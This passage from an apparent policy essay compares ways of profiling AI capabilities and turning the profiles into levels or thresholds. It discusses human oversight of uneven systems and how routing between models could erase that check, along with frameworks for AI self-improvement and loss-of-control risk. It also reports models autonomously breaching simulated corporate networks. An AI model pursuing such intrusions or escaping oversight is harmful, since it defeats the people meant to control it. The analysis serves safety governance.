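It is less clear how much an update would change the ratings. To reach level 4 in problem solving, a system has to notice problems in a complex social environment and work out how to approach them. This has little to do with number theory, so a system could become the best mathematician in the world and stay at level 3. The scales also stop at human performance, although the OECD says it may add superhuman abilities later. Even an updated profile could therefore miss the exceptional abilities that an official most needs to know about.

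The OECD could fairly reply that its scales are meant to last and that only the ratings need replacing. But a profile becomes outdated if its ratings aren't updated, and getting dozens of experts to agree on new ones is slow. Epoch AI, by contrast, can add a new model to its index once it has four usable scores.

### Comparing AI with a sample of people

One way to rely less on expert judgement is to give people and machines the same tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), sets out a plan for doing this. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

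Under the plan, testers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally with private questions it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these people it beats.

This would solve the OECD's problem with shifting baselines, since a score of 60 would mean "better than 60% of these adults" in every row. The scores would also be easy to interpret. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, and one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. However, percentages stop at 100, so a system slightly better than the best person in the sample would get the same score as one far better.

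So far this is only a plan. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say there are large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues also accept that human categories may not fit machines. AI systems take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some use lidar to sense distance with lasers, which people can't do. Tools also make results harder to interpret. A memory test measures how well a system searches if it can use the internet, but if it can't, the result doesn't describe the product people use. They would generally test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools.

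The bigger gap for an official is that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in one of the faculties affects real work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this, and insist that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the job it will do.

### Predicting success on a new task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels") and have tried to measure how well a profile predicts performance. Their argument in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* starts from the weakness of averages. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same odds of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

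ADeLe rates the tasks as well as the models. Its 18 scales start at 0 (the task doesn't need this at all) and have no upper limit, although the current instructions group everything from 5 upwards together. Eleven of the scales are for mental abilities and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical skill.

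In a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, you have to understand that she still believes the marble is in the basket. The puzzle might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Experts wrote the instructions for these ratings, and a language model applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

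The researchers then tested 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success. The paper's toy example is probably the clearest argument for a profile over a single number. In it, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail, because the task needs a 4 on the second scale and the system has only a 2. Comparing averages would predict success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25.

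Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The ADeLe Team instead reports the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. For GPT-4o, the method scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 0.81 for o1, an early reasoning model, and 0.73 for a small Llama model. Microsoft's 88% may be the figure for familiar tasks, in which case it slightly overstates how well the method predicts performance on new ones.

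These are good results, but the predictions came from software that the researchers trained on each model's earlier answers. An official reading a profile might not predict as well. The researchers compared the software with other programs that worked from the text of the questions, so the results don't directly measure how much better a profile is than a single score.

ADeLe may be more useful to officials as a check on labels. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with what the questions required. Nine got a validity score of 0%. A profile made from ordinary benchmark scores, with one of them labelled "reasoning", could easily mislead officials.

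### Which abilities to list

The OECD's list has nine abilities, DeepMind's has ten and ADeLe's has 18, and the three lists only partly overlap. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the beta, according to the summary of its technical report.

The ADeLe Team thinks the initial list of abilities matters little, as long as researchers then check which ones help to predict success. It criticises the OECD for having experts assign the levels instead of calculating them from test results, but accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and can be useful to policymakers. It also rejects finding the abilities through factor analysis, which, like principal component analysis, misses weaknesses that all the models share.

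Prediction seems the right standard, and it is also the best answer to the worry about human categories. A category borrowed from psychology is useful if it helps predict where a machine will fail, even if the machine works nothing like a mind. Neither the OECD's ratings nor DeepMind's plan has passed this test yet. ADeLe has, but only for models that are now old, and its team is asking other researchers to help update it.

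### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the method to workplace tasks in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare an AI system to a high jumper. Knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts is not much use without knowing the heights, but if she can jump two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

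The researchers started with 18 mental capabilities and had two language models rate 19,535 test questions on how much of each capability they required. They dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings disagreed too much, then merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that needed one capability tended to need certain others as well. This suggests that a longer list of abilities doesn't always contain more information, at least with the tests that exist now.

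For the other half of the comparison, 410 workers chose the five most important activities in their jobs from a list of 18, such as checking, coding and building rapport. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The researchers then scored each AI model's suitability for each activity by taking the geometric mean of its capability levels, weighted by those points. A geometric mean makes it harder for a strength to compensate for a weakness. With equal weights, capability levels of 16 and 1 have an ordinary average of 8.5 but a geometric mean of 4.

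All six models tested had similarly shaped profiles. They were best at factual memory, language and social understanding, and worst at planning, reasoning about actions, and object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight). Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable model for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order of the other four varied somewhat by activity. For example, GPT-4o mini rose to first among them for building rapport.

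This result is awkward for supporters of profiles, because if one model is best at everything, an official choosing between models needs only the ranking. The profile is more useful for deciding which work to give to AI. Prunty and colleagues combined suitability with the importance of each activity and found that research, administration and data analysis were the most promising.

However, the ranking may have been stable because the models were unevenly matched. The three OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini, are all small, and none of the six is among the leading models of late 2026. The workers also gave almost every activity similar weights, with planning, memory and language near the top. The ranking of close rivals, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, might depend much more on the activity.

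The weaknesses are also less certain than they appear in the profiles. On the study's logarithmic scale, the models averaged 5.6 for factual memory and 0.3 for object permanence. But they correctly answered 59% of the questions involving factual memory and 46% of those involving object permanence, a much smaller gap. The statistical model did not separate object permanence well from other capabilities, and the scales were not designed to make levels equivalent across capabilities. Nearly all the tests were also in text, which is poorly suited to assessing whether a system can keep track of objects.

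Another limitation is that the study asked workers how much each capability matters, not how much of it the job requires. Its scores can therefore show that one model suits an activity better than another, but not how likely either is to succeed. And workers can only describe how people do the job. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where human programmers rely on planning while AI systems often succeed by matching patterns.

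### Turning the profile back into one number

A final objection to profiles is that people will collapse them back into a single measure. The OECD did this with its own profile in May 2026, when it published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI (OECD, 2026). It compares AI's ratings on the nine scales with what each occupation needs, and sums up the difference in an AI Capability Gap Index. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to having the abilities the job requires.

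InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives the results for some of the main groups, which together cover about 900 occupations:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

This index is better than a single AI capability level because it takes account of what each job needs, but it still discards information that a labour ministry would want. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index adds up the levels AI still lacks for each job. For one job, AI needs three more levels of manipulation. For another, it needs one more level each of language, creativity and problem solving. Both jobs have a gap of 3, but the first is safe until robots improve, while the second might be exposed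 to the next language model. The two groups of workers would also need different retraining.

Press coverage gives some idea of what readers do with such an index. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* listed all nine abilities and repeated the OECD's warning that the index does not predict job losses. InvestmentNews opened with the workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk" and gave the totals first. It also included the warning, and explained near the end that a data entry clerk and a warehouse worker may both be highly exposed, but to completely different technologies. Two articles are very little evidence, but they suggest that journalists will report some of the detail if the publisher provides it. A reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs of the InvestmentNews article would still have missed it.

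A bigger problem is that the total makes it easy to forget where the ratings came from. The OECD had listed no newer ratings, so the "current" AI in the index is presumably the AI of November 2024, which would make the gaps look too wide. Using the best system for each ability makes them look too narrow, because it compares a job that needs both language and dexterity with a combined machine that doesn't exist. It is hard to say which error is larger for any given job, but the outdated ratings could matter a great deal. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, finance and parts of management.

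## The case for a level that marks the floor, with peaks shown beside it

Officials will probably end up with one number whatever researchers publish, so it matters how that number combines the separate scores. Take an invented system that scores 95, 90, 85 and 90 out of 100 in four abilities but only 20 and 10 in two others. A second system scores 65 in all six. Five common rules give these results:

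| Rule | Uneven system | Flat system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 95 | 65 |
| Average | 65 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 48.5 | 65 |
| Harmonic mean | 30.8 | 65 |
| Minimum | 10 | 65 |

The average is a form of compensatory scoring. The uneven system's extra points in four abilities exactly make up for the points it lacks in the other two. The geometric mean (multiply the six scores and take the sixth root) allows less compensation, the harmonic mean (six divided by the sum of 1/score) allows even less, and the minimum allows none.

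The rules also give different weight to the same improvement. The uneven system's average rises to 66.7 whether it gains ten points in its weakest ability or in one of the abilities at 90. Its geometric mean rises to 54.5 in the first case but only to 44.8 in the second.

The best rule depends on how someone uses the system. A hospital that needs all six abilities for one job should look at the minimum, because the weakest one limits the whole job. A criminal who needs only one ability can pick the strongest, so the police should look at the maximum. The average is a poor guide for both the hospital and the police.

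On the floor view, officials should see both a level, which marks what the system can do in every area, and the system's peaks beside it. The earlier System A (rated 5, 5, 1 and 1) would be reported as "level 1, with peaks at level 5 in mathematics and programming", and System B as "level 3, no peaks".

### An average score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a prominent attempt to score general intelligence, uses an average. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests.

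| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date, although in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still showed GPT-5 as the latest model on their website. But the table is a good test of the rules, because GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

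Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, yet their score adds the parts up. They accept that the total "could be misleading". A system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, so it would work as if it had amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile as well. They also warn that developers can make a model look more general than it is by letting it reread a very long text to make up for its lack of memory, or search the internet to make up for its unreliable recall.

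Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the same results with stricter rules. They all come from one formula, the generalised mean of n scores:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. Fourati calculated the score for values of p from −1 to 1 and averaged the results. GPT-5's score fell from 58% (its total in an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*) to 24%, and GPT-4's fell from 27% to 7%.

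The 24% depends heavily on a single zero, GPT-5's score in memory storage. GPT-5 scores 50% at p = 0.5, 16% on the geometric mean, and about 0% at both −0.5 and −1, so the stricter half of the range adds almost nothing. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with a thousandth would have given about 31%, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one to the other.

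Fourati also imagines a model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its average would be 61% instead of 58%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. An official who saw only the geometric mean might think that general ability had more than tripled, when only memory storage had improved, from nothing to poor.

In support of the lower score, Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%.

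That match is weak evidence, because the percentage a model scores depends on how hard the designers made the test. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the same puzzles in CAISI's tests, but that doesn't mean it had 79% of general intelligence. Fourati doesn't claim that any single number is enough, and recommends reporting the average and the stricter score together.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed earns nine points towards its total, even if it retains nothing from one session to the next. Yet memory matters more than speed, because a system without it can't build on experience, while a slow one can still learn. Reynolds would weight abilities by how central they are to human intelligence, and offers sample weights from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

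Oddly, the sample weights give memory storage only 7%, so they would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds presents the weights as illustrative and wants developers to publish both totals. But any weighted average lets strengths offset weaknesses, so better weights can't fully solve the problem.

The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* raises the possibility that the list of abilities may leave something out, which no scoring rule can fix. It describes a model that made a requested change and then, when the user asked about it, called the change a bad idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the cut you wanted and then tells you it looks awful. Nobody can test an ability they can't name, so a floor across the listed abilities won't include it.

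### Levels of AGI

The main scale behind the floor view comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, took the levels of self-driving cars as a model. They rate performance (how well a system does compared with people) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). Above level 0, which means no AI, the scale has five levels:

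| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
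| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. For English writing, for example, the comparison is with adults who are fluent in English.

A general system's level is its minimum performance over "most" tasks. A Competent system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but it may be Expert or Superhuman on some. In 2023, ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other things, so its overall level was Level 1, Emerging. From the start, Morris and colleagues wanted developers to publish this mix of ratings along with the overall level.

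The level depends heavily on how many abilities count as "most". If a level requires four of the six abilities, the uneven system with scores of 95, 90, 85, 90, 20 and 10 gets 85. If it requires five, the system gets 20, and if it requires all six, 10. The four-ability rule puts the system 20 points above the average that the rule is supposed to correct. Morris and colleagues expect the right share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are inconsistent too, and they leave the exact figure open. They also didn't propose a benchmark. Until both are settled, two honest evaluators could give the same system very different levels.

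*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scale with making generality explicit, but finds that it doesn't specify clearly enough how percentiles relate to levels. It also notes that there is no formal procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks, which leaves revision to the laboratory that wrote them. This would be awkward for a regulator, since the laboratory also builds the systems.

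Generality has only two settings, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five degrees of generality in response to this objection. With more degrees, an evaluator could distinguish a system that is Competent at half of all tasks from one that is Competent at nearly all.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a stricter rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. Every level has a threshold for each family and a limit on how much performance may drop when testers alter the tests. One very bad result can therefore keep a system from reaching a level, however good its other results are.

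### How low the floor is depends on the tests

One problem with a strict minimum is that the floor usually drops when evaluators divide abilities more finely. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, but this combined full marks for recognising speech with zero for rhythm and musical judgement. When Fourati used geometric means within each ability as well, the 60% fell to nearly 0%. Reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every part counted equally. With a long enough list of abilities, almost any system would have a floor of zero, and so would most people.

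Small weaknesses are also easy to miss. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes AI performance as having "holes" of high error next to areas of great competence, where a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one. A published floor is the lowest point testers have found, so further testing can only lower it.

Measurement error, by contrast, tends to make the floor look lower than it is. If a system's true score is 65 in each of ten abilities, and each test has a typical error of 5 points, the lowest of the ten results will average about 57 because at least one test is likely to go badly. Burnell and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with the best score in a human sample, and suggest the 99th percentile as a more practical standard.

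The minimum also changes only when the weakest ability does. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a floor of 0 on the ten-ability list, although GPT-5 is plainly the better model. It therefore seems necessary to base the level on most abilities rather than all of them, and to decide what share counts as "most". The OECD's rule of counting only robust and reliable performance wouldn't settle that share, but it would keep an occasional success from raising the level.

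### Measuring the peaks

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues treat the level as a general floor with peaks rising above it, and measure the unevenness with their jaggedness index. It starts from the z-scores explained earlier, clipped at a limit C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

With a limit of 3, a z-score of 5 counts as 3. The set of z′ values is the model's jaggedness profile, and the index J is their standard deviation over N tasks, where m is their average:

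J = √( ((z′₁ − m)² + … + (z′ₙ − m)²) / N )

The change from one model to the next is ΔJ = J(new) − J(old). A negative result means that the newer model is smoother. The paper uses this to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| z-score in mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 41% | 75% |
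| z-score in visual puzzles | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro that is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics, so the index fell by about 0.6 and performance on the two tests became more even.

Two tests can't show that Google's models are becoming smoother in general, and the result depends heavily on which tests one picks. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on a later test in the same series, which ordinary people can solve. If Gemini 3 Pro did equally badly on that test, its z-score would probably be at the lower limit of −3. Combined with its mathematics result, this would give an index of about 2.6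 instead of 0.91.

The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A model with perfect marks on both AIME and ARC-AGI-1 would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and an index of 0.47. Improving to perfect marks would not bring the index to zero, because the maximum AIME score is more standard deviations above the human average than the maximum ARC-AGI-1 score.

Clipping creates a more serious problem for anyone watching for danger. Suppose a model's z-score in mathematics rises from 4 to 8 while its score on visual puzzles rises from 0 to 1. The gap grows from 4 to 7, but both mathematics scores are clipped to 3, so the index falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the model appears smoother. The strongest systems now prove famous conjectures, so they are presumably well past any such limit in mathematics. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and mention a measure based on medians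 as an alternative. It would be simpler for officials to publish the unclipped peaks next to the index.

The index can also hide a peak among many ordinary results. If a model matches the human average in nineteen abilities and is three standard deviations above it in a twentieth, such as designing pathogens, its index is 0.65, which is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91.

The index also doesn't show where the peaks are. A model with a z-score of 2 in chemistry and −1 in ethical reasoning has an index of 1.5, and so does a model with the two scores reversed, though the first is more worrying. Morris and colleagues gave a very similar example in their 2023 paper, warning that a system may be dangerous if it becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning. The index may be useful to researchers who study trends, but an official needs to know which capabilities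 are the peaks and how high they are.

### Does a rising floor warn of new peaks?

Morris and colleagues argue that a rising floor should make us expect more dangerous peaks, because a higher floor is "more fertile ground" for specialised abilities. If they are right, the level would help even an official who cares only about peaks, since it would give some warning of abilities nobody has tested yet.

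The paper has no data on whether the floor tends to rise first, and some past cases suggest otherwise. AlphaGo and AlphaFold reached extraordinary peaks with no general floor. GPT-5 scored six points out of ten higher than GPT-4 in mathematics, while the lowest score among the ten abilities stayed at zero. A looser floor, the score reached on at least nine of the ten abilities, did rise from 0 to 3 points. But it rose between the same two models as the mathematics score, so it couldn't have served as a warning of that jump. Testing the claim would require measuring many successive models on the same abilities.

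Whether a higher floor predicts higher peaks probably depends on whether the "deep" or the "contingent" explanation of the common factor is right. If the deep explanation is right, a higher floor is a reason to expect higher peaks everywhere. Under the contingent one, the next peak will appear wherever developers spend their money, so their training plans would be a better warning than the floor.

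A more modest version of the argument seems stronger. A biological attack takes reasoning, practical knowledge and planning, so one very weak ability can stop it. When that ability improves, the attack may become possible even though no peak has risen. On this view, officials should watch the floor because a rise in it can itself be dangerous.

Morris and colleagues want forecasters to follow both the floor and the peaks. They warn that anyone who tracked only the floor could be surprised by sudden peaks.

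### Are uneven systems safer?

A very uneven system may be dangerous because of its weak abilities. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay creature of Jewish legend that follows its orders too literally. A system with superhuman coding skills and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences.

But weak abilities can also make a system safer. A system that programs brilliantly but can't plan or remember needs people to help it through any long project, and those people can notice what it is doing and stop it. A system without those weaknesses could carry out the whole project alone. So unevenness might raise the risk of accidents and misuse while lowering the risk that people lose control of a system. Morris and colleagues say that the relationship between unevenness and risk still needs empirical research.

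The protection works only while nobody makes up for the system's weaknesses. A criminal can supply the missing common sense, so a weakness in planning is little defence against deliberate misuse. Another AI system can also compensate. If the first system scores 95, 90, 85, 90, 20 and 10 in the six abilities, and a second scores 20, 10, 30, 20, 85 and 90, each has a floor of 10. A program that sent each step to whichever system was better at it would have a floor of 85, provided it could tell which system to use and pass work between them without errors.

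Morris and colleagues suggest publishing jaggedness profiles in a form that AI agents can read and use to choose the best model or tool for each task. This would be useful, but would also make it easier to combine uneven models and tools into a system with even capabilities. A regulator who relied on a model's low floor as a safeguard would therefore need to check which other models and tools that model could use.

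Morris and colleagues expect uneven AI systems to work alongside people, who would still be needed for whatever the AI does badly. More even systems might have little effect on jobs until they became cheap enough, and then replace workers very quickly. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a labour ministry a reason to watch the floor as well as the peaks.

Peaks can also matter a great deal in a model with a modest level. AI research seems to depend heavily on engineering work, so a model that is excellent at coding could speed it up even if its own research ideas were poor. In 2023, Morris and colleagues linked job losses mainly to the Expert level, and the most extreme risks to the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. By 2026, Morris and colleagues allowed that a Competent floor with the right peaks might bring changes they had previously expected only at higher levels. If so, an official can't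 infer the risk from the level, even when the level is accurate.

They also give reasons to doubt their proposal, including that information about jaggedness may confuse the people it is meant to help. They hope education and good design will prevent this, but they haven't tested whether readers understand a floor with peaks better than a plain score.

The unevenness of a finished product may matter more than that of the model inside it, because tools can make up for a model's weaknesses and a bad interface can hide its strengths. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write good prompts. A skilled attacker would not have that difficulty, so a level based on what ordinary users experience could understate the risk.

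Finally, jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at. Morris and colleagues think AI will probably stay jagged, and that the peaks are worth tracking in the meantime even if it doesn't. If AI became evenly capable, there would be no peaks left to list, and the level alone would be an adequate summary.

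## The case for thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities

An official with a list of a system's strongest abilities must still work out which of them matter. A system can be far better than any human at number theory and chess without needing new safeguards. Severe harm is more likely to come from a few abilities, mainly cyber attack, the design of biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress in the other two.

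Supporters of capability thresholds conclude that safety decisions should not be based on a system's general level. They want developers and governments to test for each dangerous ability separately and to agree beforehand what happens when a system reaches a threshold.

An average can mislead in either direction. If a new model gets better at translation and tax law, its average rises, but it may be no more dangerous. If it improves only at breaking into computers, and that is one of twenty equally weighted abilities, a 40-point gain raises the average by just 2 points.

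This view has had the most influence on AI companies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Most of the policies include capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

### How the developers' thresholds work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three tracked fields, each with two thresholds. In shortened form, version 2 (April 2025) defines them like this:

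| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
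| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. OpenAI rates each field separately and gives no overall grade, so a model can be Critical in one field and below High in another.

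The definitions leave room for judgement, such as how many systems count as "many". In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity, and tightened its precautions. By the release in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Taking precautions before the evidence is conclusive seems sensible, because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

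Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly sets "critical capability levels", the points in fields such as cyber attack at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its original announcement to add "tracked capability levels" in some fields. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Most such policies share this weakness, because the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it.

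Anthropic used to give each model a single tier, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level was a set of safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the next set in place in time. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the 2024 version of the policy, in which ASL-2 was the standard for then-current models. Dangerous ability in either weapons development or autonomous AI research could move a model up to ASL-3.

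An ASL therefore worked more like the maximum rule than like the general capability level it resembled, because one dangerous ability was enough to raise it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 on its release in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons, so the "3" was not a grade for the model's overall ability.

A single tier makes sense for protecting a model from theft. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gets all its abilities, so the security has to match the most dangerous of them. Safeguards on use can be narrower. For example, a company can block questions about pathogens without restricting help with programming.

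Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. The notes on AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are now in an appendix.

### Training compute in European law

The European Union's AI Act starts from a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model doesn't have systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the classification to models below the threshold.

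A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit.

Compute has the advantage that a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor guide even to general ability. On its general index, Epoch AI gives Llama 3.1-405B a score of 129 and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small Chinese model from April 2026, a score of 145. The Qwen model scores higher but is very probably below the compute limit. It uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so by the same estimate it would have needed over 500 trillion training tokens to reach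 the limit, more than thirty times as many as Llama was trained on.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, is much closer to the threshold view. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for the same four. In effect, the EU uses one number to decide which developers have to look for danger, and a list of specific risks to set out what they should look for. This seems a reasonable use of a crude measure, as long as nobody assumes that a model below that number is safe.

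### A small step on the index and a large one in cyber attack

Two OpenAI models show how far a general score and a dangerous ability can diverge. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores on Epoch AI's index of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, from September. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the difference equals about three and a half months of progress. It is also smaller than the width of Sol's 90% interval, 158.7 to 164.4. On Artificial Analysis's index, both models score 61.

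The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. It built the network after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through an easier network, The Last Ones, in April 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security, and the institute did not deliberately plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol failed in every attempt and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

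EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, with an unrelated technical fault stopping the other, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

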